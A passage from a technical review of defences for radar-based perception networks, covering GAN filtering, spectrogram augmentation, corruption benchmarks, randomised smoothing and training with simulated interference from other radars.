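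Checking that the sensors agree might catch some of these attacks. However, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, lists the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the field's gaps.

### AOHDL: a generative network as a defence

Akhtar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AOHDL*, present a defence for automotive FMCW radar that could be confused with adversarial training because of its name and vocabulary. Two networks turn the radar data into feature maps, one based on successive pulses and the other on range and Doppler. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then identifies attacks, and then another network combines the features and predicts the target's range and speed.

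A GAN consists of a generator G, which produces artificial data from random input z, and a discriminator D, which tries to tell them from real data x. In the standard form, they train against each other on

min over G, max over D of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

A GAN's training objective resembles the min-max objective of adversarial training, but its generator has no perturbation budget. The generator learns to produce data that pass as real, which may not be the data that most mislead the network predicting range and speed. In AOHDL, the GAN filters data before they reach that network, and training the GAN does not by itself make the network more robust.

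In simulations, Akhtar and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.40% without an attack, 97.52% under attack, and 99.10% under attack with the GAN. The GAN thus cut the error rate under attack from 2.48% to 0.90%. But this is a weak test of the defence, because the attack lowered the undefended system's accuracy by less than two points, whereas PGD reduced the accuracy of Czerkawski and colleagues' standard activity classifiers to zero. A stronger test would also give the attacker access to the GAN, so that each perturbation has to both pass the discriminator and mislead the final network.

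### Defences against one kind of point change

Attacks on point clouds can add, remove or shift points. Ji and colleagues found that most defences handle only one or two of these changes. They worked with classifiers of general 3D shapes, not of radar or lidar scenes. Their remedy, hybrid training, divides the examples of each class equally among several attacks that together cover all three changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent under three attacks that shift points.

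| Defence | AOF | GeoA3 | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.3 | 31.4 |
| Removing outlying points | 68.5 | 73.2 | 59.1 |
| Hybrid training | 73.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 |

The attackers in these tests knew the architecture but not the weights or the defence, so an attack designed against the defended network itself would probably lower the figures.

Lidar results show that an attack's effect can depend heavily on how it changes the point cloud. Chandorkar and colleagues attacked CenterPoint, a lidar detector without adversarial training, on nuScenes. For cars, adding points lowered AP by 3.9%, removing points by 15.1% and shifting them by 65.5%. A test that only added points would have made car detection look almost immune to attack. Adding points did more harm to the detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, lowering AP by 21.9%.

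Removing outliers is a poor choice for radar, even though it helped with 3D shapes. It deletes points that lie far from their nearest neighbours, so even without an attack it could hide a pedestrian who appears as only one or two points. Hybrid training suits radar better if it limits the changes to each object and includes false speeds and strengths among those changes. It should also renew the examples during training, which Ji and colleagues' procedure does not do.

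## Augmenting spectrograms with noise and distortions

Augmentation takes far less computing time than adversarial training because it doesn't require attacking the network. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on radar recordings of people indoors and in water. Adversarial training and SpecAugment, a technique borrowed from speech recognition, each cut the errors on distorted spectrograms by roughly a quarter. Zhou and colleagues did not test any of the networks against attacks, so the comparison does not show how well each would resist a deliberate perturbation.

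### The physical change behind each distortion

Gaussian noise imitates the electronic noise of the receiver. In a real radar, this noise enters before the Fourier transforms and adds about the same power to every cell. On a decibel scale, noise as strong as a faint cell raises that cell by 3 dB on average, but raises a cell 20 dB stronger by only 0.04 dB. Adding equally strong noise to every cell of a decibel spectrogram does not reproduce this difference. *PECL* (2025), a network for indoor activities, comes closer by adding strong noise during training to cells below 30% of the peak power, moderate noise to those between 30% and 60%, and none to stronger cells. Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for bursts from other radars, which are easier to simulate in the raw samples.

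Raising a spectrogram's background level imitates a weaker echo or stronger clutter. Zhou and colleagues use a CFAR detector to separate the moving body from the background, then raise only the background cells, so the pattern of movement stays intact but stands out less.

Time warping changes the pace of a movement. It is one of three distortions in *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019), a method developed for speech. It moves a randomly chosen moment earlier or later, which stretches one side of the spectrogram and compresses the other. If the middle of a 224-column spectrogram moves 40 columns later, the first half becomes 36% longer and the second half 36% shorter. This only roughly resembles a person who starts slowly and then speeds up, because limbs must move faster to complete the same movement in less time, and time warping leaves the speed axis unchanged. The compressed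 half therefore fits someone who makes smaller movements at a quicker pace.

The other two distortions in SpecAugment are masks. A time mask blanks out a run of consecutive columns, as if something had blocked the radar's view. The program picks a random width between zero and a set maximum, then a random position. A frequency mask does the same to consecutive rows. In speech, this simulates losing part of the sound spectrum, but a radar rarely loses a whole band of speeds, such as 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. The main exception is near zero, where the filter that removes stationary objects also removes slow movement. A frequency mask may still help by discouraging the network from relying on one narrow band of speeds.

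Doppler scaling stretches or compresses the speed axis to imitate a person moving in another direction. A radar measures only speed along its line of sight, so someone walking at 60 degrees to that line appears to move at half their true speed. Scaling the whole spectrogram by a single factor is an approximation, because the torso, arms and legs do not all move in the same direction.

Blurring a spectrogram averages neighbouring cells, which imitates coarser resolution. A standard image blur affects both axes equally, whereas changing the length of the radar's time window sharpens one axis and blurs the other. Blurring along only one axis is therefore closer to the effect of a different radar setting.

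### Image augmentations that fail on radar data

Rotation is the clearest example of an image augmentation that fails on spectrograms, because their axes are time and speed. Rotating a 224 by 224 spectrogram by 15 degrees makes a level trace climb or fall by 60 rows from one side to the other, so a person walking at a steady pace seems to speed up or slow down. *WISE-HAR* (2026), which recognises activities from Wi-Fi signals, nevertheless trains with rotations of up to 15 degrees. *Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2020) warns that image-style rotation and scaling can produce physically impossible samples, which make the trained network worse.

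Whether a spectrogram keeps its label when flipped along the speed axis depends on the task. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022), which uses radar to count people, points out that such a flip turns someone who approaches into someone who walks away, but the number of people stays the same. The networks of Czerkawski and colleagues, however, associated "standing up" with movement towards the radar and "sitting down" with movement away from it, so a flip could make one activity look like the other. *FMNet* (2021), which presents a network that cleans up noisy spectrograms, is stricter and rules out all cropping, rotation and flipping because every row has a physical meaning. That is too strict for flips along the speed axis. Reversing the time axis is worse, because a reversed recording of someone sitting down resembles someone standing up with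 their back to the radar.

Cropping can also shift the velocities in a spectrogram. The image augmentation that Zhou and colleagues tested cuts a random 200 by 200 region out of the spectrogram and enlarges it to 224 by 224. Unless the region is vertically centred, this moves the zero-speed row by up to 13 rows. For their 77 GHz radar, that is about 0.35 metres per second if the chirps follow one another without a pause, so a person floating on the spot would appear to drift. Changes in brightness and contrast are more acceptable because they roughly correspond to changes in signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio, but changes in hue have no radar equivalent.

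Two experiments suggest that augmentations based on radar physics are worth the effort. *RADIO* (2020) used a 300 GHz radar to classify six objects, including a bicycle, a traffic cone and a mannequin. The network was trained on images taken at 3.8 metres and tested on images taken at 6.3 metres. Its accuracy was about 80% when trained with shifted and mirrored copies, and 99.79% when an equally large training set also imitated changes in distance, speckle (multiplicative noise) and background level. The test suited the method because the altered copies imitated the change in distance between the training and test images. In rooms with several objects, the network reached an mAP of only 66.28%, even when given the exact position of each object.

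*Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect with much more data. The researchers trained a network on 24 hours of millimetre-wave recordings to predict which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. Without augmentation, its test loss was 5.87% higher than with the full set of augmentations. With only flips and changes to signal strength and phase, the loss was still 3.89% higher, so most of the gain depended on the remaining augmentations, which rescale range and speed.

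Unrealistic spectrograms can also be useful if the network learns to reject them. *Radar-Based Swimming Activity Recognition with Temporal Dynamic Convolution and Spectral Data Augmentation* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines physically faithful augmentations with "negative" ones that penalise unrealistic examples.

### Two datasets and nine corruptions

Zhou and colleagues compared training methods on two sets of recordings. The indoor set is the 5.8 GHz collection that Czerkawski and colleagues also trained on, and it covers 20 volunteers doing six activities. The aquatic set comes from a 77 GHz radar and covers floating, struggling, backstroke, breaststroke and freestyle. Zhou and colleagues cut its 20- or 40-second recordings into 20-frame clips that overlap by half, giving about 600 clips per activity. This task is harder than the indoor one because a clip may contain only part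 of a stroke and water hides much of the body. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether overlapping clips from one recording could appear in both the training and test data, which would make the aquatic accuracies too high.

The test distortions, which Zhou and colleagues call corruptions, fall into three groups:

| Group | Corruption | Settings, in the published order |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Different window length | 256, 64, 32 and 16 (normally 128) |
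| | Dropped frames | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 time steps |
| | Stretching or compression | 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.7 times the length |
| | Masking | 0.9 to 0.5 times a base share set for each activity |
| Speed | Coarser resolution | 64, 32 and 16 transform points (normally 128) |
| | Shuffling of neighbouring cells | Blocks 2 to 6 times the base size |
| | Scaling | 2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 times the height |
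| Strength | Raised background | Signal-to-noise ratio lower by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 dB |
| | Gaussian noise | 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15 |

Dropping frames imitates an unreliable data connection, and shuffling imitates the random positions of the body's reflecting points. Zhou and colleagues set the masks using the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

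Some of the settings are harsher than their explanations suggest. Zhou and colleagues describe the speed scaling as slight, but a factor of 0.125 is equivalent to turning a person who is walking straight at the radar until they walk at 83 degrees to its line of sight. They also meant to keep stretched recordings of walking within ordinary walking speeds, but with factors from 0.5 to 1.7, the fastest version of a recording is more than three times the pace of the slowest, which is too wide a range for any single recording. The noise values are ambiguous because they are labelled as a signal-to-noise ratio but given in a unit of power. The noise is 5 to 15 dB stronger than the signal if the values are noise powers, as their order suggests, and 5 to 15 dB weaker if they are ratios.

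### Mean corruption error

To compare networks, Zhou and colleagues add up a network's error rates over all severity levels of a corruption and divide by the same sum for a baseline network, here a ResNet-18 with standard training:

CE(i) = Σ [1 − A(i, l)] / Σ [1 − A₀(i, l)]

The corruption error (CE) for a given corruption is the sum of a network's error rates across all severity levels, divided by the same sum for a baseline network. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of recordings at five severities, and another network misclassifies 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The second network's CE is then 100/150, or 0.67, which means it makes a third fewer errors than the baseline.

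The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the nine corruptions. For the adversarially trained network on the indoor data, the mCE is 0.73, with CE values ranging from 0.37 for Gaussian noise to 1.17 for time masks.

Every corruption counts equally, no matter how rarely it occurs or how few errors the baseline makes on it. An increase in the error rate from 2% to 4% doubles the CE, as does an increase from 40% to 80%.

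### Results for ResNet-18

For adversarial training, Zhou and colleagues generated PGD examples with ε = 0.1. Their version of SpecAugment masked up to half of the time axis and up to 15% of the speed axis. Their image augmentation combined brightness and contrast changes, random crops and blur. The row "all three" refers to these methods used together.

| Training | Indoor clean accuracy | Indoor mCE | Aquatic clean accuracy | Aquatic mCE |
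|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 94.8% | 0.73 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| SpecAugment | 95.8% | 0.70 | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| Image augmentation | 96.9% | 0.80 | 87.5% | 0.99 |
| All three | 93.8% | 0.79 | 88.4% | 0.68 |

On the indoor data, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point. SpecAugment did not lower it and had the lowest mCE. Combining all three methods lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and gave a higher mCE than either adversarial training or SpecAugment alone. On the aquatic data, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and SpecAugment raised it by 2.2. The combination had the lowest mCE on this data, 0.68, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that combining augmentation with adversarial training balances accuracy and robustness, but only the aquatic results support that.

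The indoor differences in clean accuracy are too small to rank the methods. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 384 recordings, so the one-point loss would come from only four recordings. Sampling error alone is about one point, and Zhou and colleagues report only one result for each training method.

The errors for individual corruptions are more informative than the averages. In each pair below, the first CE is for the indoor data and the second is for the aquatic data.

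| Corruption | Adversarial | SpecAugment | Image augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised background | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 1.27 | 0.20 / 0.32 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.37 / 0.56 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.52 |
| Speed scaling | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.16 / 0.59 |
| Time scaling | 0.67 / 0.89 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 1.75 |
| Time mask | 1.17 / 0.62 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 1.19 / 0.83 |

Both kinds of augmentation helped most against distortions that resembled the ones used in training. SpecAugment trains on time masks and did best against them. Image augmentation trains on contrast changes and enlarged crops, and did best against raised backgrounds and speed scaling. Adversarial training used none of the nine corruptions, yet it reduced errors for eight of them indoors and for all nine in the water. It is therefore the better choice when the designer cannot predict which distortions will occur.

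Zhou and colleagues credit time warping for making networks trained with SpecAugment resistant to distortions in time, but they did not test SpecAugment's parts separately. In speech recognition, Park and colleagues found that warping mattered least. Removing it raised the word error rate from 10.0% to 10.1%, while removing either kind of mask raised it to about 11%. They also found that networks trained with SpecAugment tended to underfit rather than overfit, so larger networks and longer training helped. Underfitting might explain why time shifts did not help Czerkawski and colleagues' smaller network.

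A network can have high clean accuracy but low robustness. Adding an attention module to the standard ResNet-18 raised its clean accuracy on the aquatic data from 88.7% to 90.9%, matching SpecAugment. However, its mCE was 1.03, and it made 73% more errors than the baseline when the background was raised. Maps of the cells that influenced its decisions suggest that this was because it relied heavily on the background. After training with all three methods, the plain ResNet-18 relied more on the movement itself.

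None of these figures measures robust accuracy, and a network with an mCE of 0.70 could fail completely under attack. Czerkawski and colleagues' standard networks were trained with strong noise and still scored zero under PGD.

### Cadence-velocity diagrams under distortion

Cadence-velocity diagrams, which looked promising against PGD, did badly here. With CVD input, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 93.5% indoors and by 10.3 points to 78.5% in the water. Its mCE was 1.30 indoors and 1.71 in the water, the highest aquatic figure of any network in the study. Distortions in time did the most harm. Stretching or compressing the aquatic recordings caused 3.3 times as many errors as in the baseline, and dropping frames caused 2.7 times as many. The diagrams helped against a raised background, with a CE of 0.28 indoors and 0.63 in the water.

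The two findings are compatible. A CVD hardly changes when a repeating movement starts later, which is the distortion Czerkawski and colleagues tested. But if the movement becomes 1.7 times slower, every cadence falls by the same factor. Zhou and colleagues add that a short clip may not contain a full cycle of the movement, so the transform can obscure the local patterns that identify a stroke. A designer might therefore use CVDs for long recordings of regular movement, but not for short clips from continuous monitoring.

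### Randomised smoothing

Training on noise alone does not guarantee robustness against an attack, but combining it with predictions over many noisy copies of each input can. In this method, called randomised smoothing, the defender trains the network on inputs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new input, the program runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer, or no answer if the lead could be due to chance.

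Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − Φ⁻¹(p(B))]

can change the outcome of the vote. Here p(A) is the probability that the network gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and p(B) is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.25, p(A) is 0.90 and p(B) is 0.10, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.32.

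The proof considers the worst-case network for a given perturbation. The perturbation shifts all the noisy copies together, and the leading answer loses the most votes when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. With two classes, the leading answer's share of the votes then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. In the example, this share reaches one half when ‖δ‖ is 0.32. The true probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates them from the votes, using a cautious lower limit for p(A) and upper limit for p(B).

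An L2 radius of 0.32 is very small for a spectrogram. Spread evenly over 224 by 224 cells, it allows each cell to change by 0.0014. An L∞ budget of 0.10 allows an L2 norm of 22.4, which is 70 times as large. Certifying a radius of 22.4 with a p(A) of 0.99 and only two classes would require a σ of about 9.6 for cell values between 0 and 1, and noise that strong would obscure the movement. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a network with 67% clean accuracy, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0, using a network with 44% clean accuracy.

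### A certified Wi-Fi gesture recogniser

In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied randomised smoothing to Wi-Fi recordings of 276 sign-language gestures. They expressed the certified radius R as a power ratio, (R/‖x‖)², where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the input. With training noise at half the signal's power and 100,000 votes per recording, they certified 70.1% of samples against perturbations with 0.00005 times the signal's power (43 dB below it), which is a ten-thousandth of the training noise's power. The share fell to 27% with training noise at a fifth of the signal's power, and to 26% with noise at 1.5 times the signal's power.

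Yin and colleagues also tested the defences with attacks ten times as powerful as the certified limit. One of these attacks, DeepFool, searches for the point nearest the original input at which the network's output changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | PGD success | DeepFool success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.6% | 61% | 86–90% | 91% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 93.1% | 6% | 15% | 75% |
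| Adversarial, with PGD | 86.7% | 8% | 14% | 46% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 7% | 29% | 14% |

Smoothing preserved clean accuracy and resisted DeepFool much better than the two adversarially trained networks, neither of which had been trained on that attack. It was weaker against PGD, and a stronger attack might widen that gap. An attacker who knows about the voting can average the gradient over many noisy copies, but Yin and colleagues do not describe doing so. At the reported speeds, training with smoothing took about 9 minutes, compared with more than 4 hours for PGD training, but each classification requires running the network many times.

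All of these attacks were digital. But the proof holds for any classifier, so a radar designer could treat the whole processing chain, including the CFAR threshold, as part of the classifier and add the noise to the raw IF samples. The certified radius would then set the maximum energy of an injected signal that the guarantee covers, whatever its waveform. At the ratio that Yin and colleagues certified, the guarantee would cover only signals at least 43 dB weaker than the received signal, whereas the injected signal in the earlier example was 40 dB stronger than the person's echo.

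## Augmenting raw data with interference from other radars

Automotive radars share a frequency band without coordinating their transmissions, so they can interfere with one another in ordinary traffic. Another car's signal usually arrives much stronger than an echo because it travels only one way. In the most common case, according to Rock and colleagues, the two radars use different settings, and the interference leaves short bursts in the IF signal. A defender can simulate such bursts, add them to raw recordings and train on the result. Unlike most adversarial examples, these alterations could come from a real transmitter.

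### How a crossing chirp becomes a burst

An echo from a single object leaves the mixer as a steady tone. With a chirp of another slope, the difference between the transmitted and received frequencies changes steadily, and it passes through zero at the moment the two chirps cross. The receiver's filter passes the signal only while the difference is small. If it passes differences of up to ±F, the burst lasts

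T(burst) = 2F / |S − S(i)|

where S is the slope of the victim, the radar that suffers the interference, and S(i) is the slope of the interferer. Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020), in *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals*, built a large set of simulated signals on this model.

Suppose the radar's chirp has a slope of 20 MHz per microsecond, the interferer's has a slope of 15, and the filter passes ±10 MHz. The frequency difference between the two chirps changes by 5 MHz every microsecond, so it crosses the filter's 20 MHz passband in 4 microseconds. The interference therefore lasts for 8% of a 50-microsecond chirp. If the interferer's slope were 19 MHz per microsecond, the interference would last 20 microseconds, and above 19.6 it could fill the whole chirp.

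The burst is a small chirp that runs through every frequency the filter passes, so the range transform spreads its energy over all distances, while an echo collects in one cell. At 20 complex samples per microsecond, the chirp in the example has 1,000 samples and the burst has 80. If the burst is 40 dB stronger than a pedestrian's echo and hits each of 128 chirps at a random point, the echo is still about 22 dB above the burst in the range-Doppler map. At four times the distance, the same pedestrian's echo would be 24 dB weaker and would disappear.

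What happens in the second transform depends on how the bursts line up from one chirp to the next. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Radar-STDA*, simulated seven combinations of settings for two 77 GHz radars:

| Interferer compared with the victim | Effect on the range-Doppler map |
|---|---|
| Same settings | False object |
| Twice the bandwidth and twice the duration | False object |
| Same slope, carrier 20 MHz lower | Hardly any |
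| Duration 10% longer, with the same or twice the bandwidth | Raised noise floor |
| Twice the duration or twice the bandwidth | Ridge |

The crossing model explains these results. Doubling both bandwidth and duration leaves the slope unchanged, so the two chirps run parallel and their difference is a steady tone, like an echo. If the parallel chirps are 20 MHz apart, the filter can remove the tone. When the interferer's chirps are 10% longer, the crossing point moves from chirp to chirp and the energy spreads over all speeds, whereas chirps exactly twice as long cross at the same point each time, so the energy is concentrated at a few speeds.

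Real radars show some of the same effects. In the field tests of *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026), the signal-to-noise ratio fell as more interferers were active. A radar with a fixed detection threshold reported false objects that a radar with CFAR detection avoided, although CFAR can miss faint objects.

### Adding bursts to recordings

1. **Start from raw samples.** The defender needs IF samples recorded without interference. A data set that holds only maps or spectrograms is not enough.
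2. **Draw the interferers.** For each one, the program draws a start frequency, bandwidth, chirp duration, number of chirps, direction and power. Oswald, Toth and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Training of Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, draw one to three interferers with chirps of 12 to 24 microseconds and bandwidths of 150 to 250 MHz. Their own radar's chirps last 12.8 microseconds and cover 270 MHz.
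3. **Find the crossings.** The program draws a start time, works out where the chirps cross, and computes a burst for each crossing, including the effect of the receiver's filter.
4. **Add the bursts.** It scales them to the chosen power and adds them to the samples of every antenna, with the phase differences that belong to the chosen direction.
5. **Run the normal processing.** The labels stay the same. The clean version is worth keeping, because a denoising network needs it as a target.

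Drawing new interference bursts in every epoch gives more variety than storing a fixed set. Some must also be strong enough to hide objects. Oswald and colleagues point out that their network learns to remove interference only by uncovering hidden objects.

The ranges in the second step determine which kinds of interference the network is trained on. In Oswald and colleagues' data, the victim's slope is 21.1 MHz per microsecond and the interferers' slopes lie between 6.3 and 20.8, so no interferer's chirp is exactly parallel to the victim's. Ristea and colleagues draw slopes from zero to 1.5 times the victim's. If their receiver passes ±20 MHz, half of the bursts last less than 1.7 microseconds of a 25.6-microsecond chirp, and only about 3% of the draws could produce interference that lasts the whole chirp. Yet *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW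 Automotive Radars* (2026) considers interference between radars with similar settings likely in practice, and a safety risk. To train the network on such cases, a defender should deliberately draw some of the slopes close to the victim's.

Published settings need checking before anyone copies them. Liu and colleagues list a bandwidth of 153.6 MHz and a sweep duration of 21.12 microseconds for their victim radar, which would imply a slope of 7.3 MHz per microsecond. But the radar sampled only 5.12 microseconds of each sweep, and its stated maximum range fits a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond. With an interferer at 15 MHz per microsecond, using a victim slope of 7.3 instead of 30 makes the interference bursts about twice as long.

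Rock and colleagues checked their simulated bursts against a real one. They recorded interference from a second radar in a static scene, where they could subtract most of the echoes, and reconstructed it with the burst model. The measured burst ran from about 5 to 9 microseconds into the chirp. The simulated burst matched its position, length and general form, but not the exact shape of its envelope, because the response of the receiver's analogue filters was unknown. When they added each burst to a recording of a bus 35 metres away, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 22 to about 10 dB in both cases, and the resulting maps were hard to tell apart. This was one comparison with one sensor, but it supports using simulated bursts for training.

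### Why noise on the finished map is a poor substitute

Adding random noise to each cell of a finished map is much easier. This imitates reasonably well the raised noise floor that appears when bursts land all over the chirps, but it does not produce ridges, false objects, or the pattern that appears when the interferer hits only a few chirps. If two of 128 chirps contain a burst, their contributions reinforce each other in some cells and cancel in others, which covers the map with regular stripes.

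Interference also enters before the radar takes magnitudes, so it can weaken an echo as well as strengthen it. It comes from a direction, and the same burst reaches all the antennas with matching phases, which can give it a false angle. Independent noise in each antenna's map has no direction. *Deep Generative Models for Bayesian Inference on High-Rate Sensor Data* (2025) treats interference as structured noise and notes that radars generally remove it from the raw data, before it leaks into the other dimensions.

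*Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* added Gaussian noise to range-Doppler images. It reports that training directly on noisy inputs takes longer and can lead to underfitting, so the method needed a special training scheme. Interference bursts could cause similar problems if they are too strong. Neither Oswald and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a second network on white noise for comparison, so the argument for using bursts is based on physics rather than a measured improvement.

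### Denoising ahead of the detector

Researchers have used most of this data to train denoising networks, which take an interfered signal and return a clean one for the usual detector. Rock, Toth and colleagues (2019) did this with fully simulated scenes in *Complex Signal Denoising and Interference Mitigation for Automotive Radar*. *Fully Convolutional Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2020) introduced ARIM, a public data set with one interferer per signal, which Ristea and colleagues then extended to three interferers in ARIM-v2. Later data sets add simulated interference to real recordings, which also contain clutter and the sensor's own flaws. Ra-inf, by Liu and colleagues, combines 54,967 frames from a moving car with seven levels of interference.

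| Data set | Echoes | Interferers | Size | Signal relative to interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and colleagues, 2019 | Simulated | 1–3 | 2,500 scenes | −60 to −20 dB |
| ARIM | Simulated | 1 | 48,000 signals | −5 to 40 dB |
| ARIM-v2 | Simulated | 1–3 | 144,000 signals | −5 to 40 dB |
| Oswald and colleagues | Recorded in a city | 1–3 | 3,000 maps | 10 to 30 dB |
| Ra-inf | Recorded on roads | 1 | 384,769 maps | −5 to 25 dB |

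The ratios in the last column are not directly comparable, because Oswald and colleagues count noise together with the signal, while Liu and colleagues count it together with the interference. The ratio also depends on the processing stage at which it applies.

The usual baseline is zeroing, which sets the affected samples to zero. It would work well for the 4-microsecond burst, because losing 8% of the samples weakens an echo by only 0.7 dB. It does worse when bursts are long or when the radar misjudges where they begin. On ARIM, zeroing improved the signal-to-noise ratio of the strongest object by 5.4 dB, while the better of two networks improved it by 13.1 dB, to practically the level of the clean signal. On ARIM-v2, a later network reduced the error in phase, which matters for measuring speed and direction, from 12.6 to 6.6 degrees.

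These networks can be small enough for a radar chip. One of Rock and colleagues' later designs has 1,584 weights and reached an F1 score of 0.896 on city recordings with simulated bursts. Storing its values in 8 bits each cut its memory use by three quarters and barely changed the score.

Liu and colleagues' network takes three successive maps as input. After denoising, a CFAR detector found 87.2% of the true peaks, compared with 58.3% after zeroing and 89.2% on clean maps. They call this figure average precision, but it is recall, since it ignores false alarms. They also split the data at random although every frame occurs at seven levels of interference, so versions of the same frame could appear in both training and test data. The network probably does outperform zeroing, but on new roads its results may fall further below those from clean maps.

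*RIMformer* (2024) uses a transformer for denoising, while *RIME-Net* learns from unpaired data, so it does not need a clean version of each interfered map. However, according to *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025), denoising at the receiver, including with deep learning, gets worse as the number of interferers grows.

### Training for detection

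A detector can miss objects in a denoised map even when the map looks good. Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a denoising network to reproduce the clean recording's detections rather than its map. The network's output passes through a fixed CFAR detector, whose threshold they smooth during training, and the loss compares the resulting detections with those from the clean recording. The table gives the best F1 score for each training target.

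| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to match the clean detections | 0.921 |
| Network trained to match the clean magnitudes | 0.835 |
| Network trained to match the clean complex values | 0.712 |
| Zeroing | 0.655 |
| No mitigation | 0.306 |

The best of these networks reproduced the clean magnitudes poorly, with a squared error about 13 times that of the network in the second row. It had learned to bring out the shapes of object peaks and suppress everything else. The scores are based on what the CFAR detector finds in the clean recording, so a network is not penalized for missing an object that the detector also missed there.

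A neural detector can go one step further and train directly on interfered data, with no separate denoising:

min over θ of E[ average over b of L(θ, F(s + b), y) ]

Here s is the raw recording, b a randomly drawn set of bursts, F the radar's processing and y the true boxes. This is ordinary augmentation applied at the start of the processing chain. *Region based Single-Stage Interference Mitigation and Target Detection* (Dubey, Fuchs and colleagues, 2020) used a single network to detect objects directly under varying interference, focusing mainly on road users who reflect radar weakly. More recent evidence for this design is hard to find. Liu and colleagues list as future work a network that suppresses interference while detecting objects, and *Rad-R* (2026) identifies a related gap in that no public benchmark shows how controlled faults in radar hardware affect the networks that interpret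 the data.

Training a neural detector directly on data with added interference is simpler than using a denoising network, since it needs only the original labels and adds no computation in the car. A denoising network suits a radar whose CFAR detector must stay unchanged, but it can introduce errors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two older networks removed a real object along with the interference, and a later detector could not have recovered it. If a car uses both a denoiser and a neural detector, the detector should be trained on the denoiser's output, including such errors.

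In either design, if an interference burst completely hides a pedestrian, training with the label "pedestrian" rewards the detector for guessing. The defender can leave out objects whose peaks no longer rise above the background, or keep them only when the network also sees earlier frames.

### What random bursts teach about deliberate attack

Training with random bursts prepares a network for average interference but not for the worst case. The gap between the two depends on what the attacker can control. An attacker with an ordinary chirp radar can choose the start frequency, slope, timing, direction, power and a few other settings. Three such radars have about 20 settings in total, and random draws can cover these far better than they can cover the 32,768 separate samples in a frame of Zhou and colleagues' 77 GHz radar. An attacker who can transmit any waveform has much more freedom, and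 this training does not prepare the network for a waveform optimised against it.

The defender can narrow the gap without computing gradients. For each recording, the program draws ten random sets of interferers, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. If 5% of random draws fool the network, the chance that at least one in ten does so is about 40%. Every example is still physically possible, because the interferers are drawn only from real radar settings. No published radar results are available for this method, so how much it would help is unknown.

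The interference in a dataset may also be too weak. In the earlier calculation, the transmitter's signal was 40 dB stronger than a pedestrian's echo. Rock and colleagues' 2019 data include ratios that extreme, but in ARIM-v2 the interference is at most 5 dB stronger than the signal. A network trained on ARIM-v2 may therefore have had no examples of interference as strong as an attacker standing by the road with an ordinary radar could produce.

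The burst model also covers only chirps. The journal version of the 2025 review, *Deep generative models for Bayesian inference on high-rate sensor data*, notes that no standard specifies the waveform of automotive radars, and lists stepped-frequency and frequency-coded signals among those in use. In *Memory-efficient 1D Neural Network for PMCW Interference Mitigation in FMCW-based Sensing Systems*, Yoon, Cho and Lee built a separate network for interference from radars that switch the phase of a continuous wave instead of sweeping its frequency. An attacker could choose any of these signals, so the training data should include them.

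Even for accidental interference, some radar engineers do not yet trust neural networks. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (2025) prefers a method based on a signal model because the robustness of neural networks in this role is unproven. Oswald and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee their own network's behaviour if the sensor drifts or the weather changes. A denoising network also gives an attacker a second target, since an attacker who transmits a signal that makes the network erase a pedestrian's peak does not have to fool the detector.

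## Measuring robust accuracy and its cost in clean accuracy

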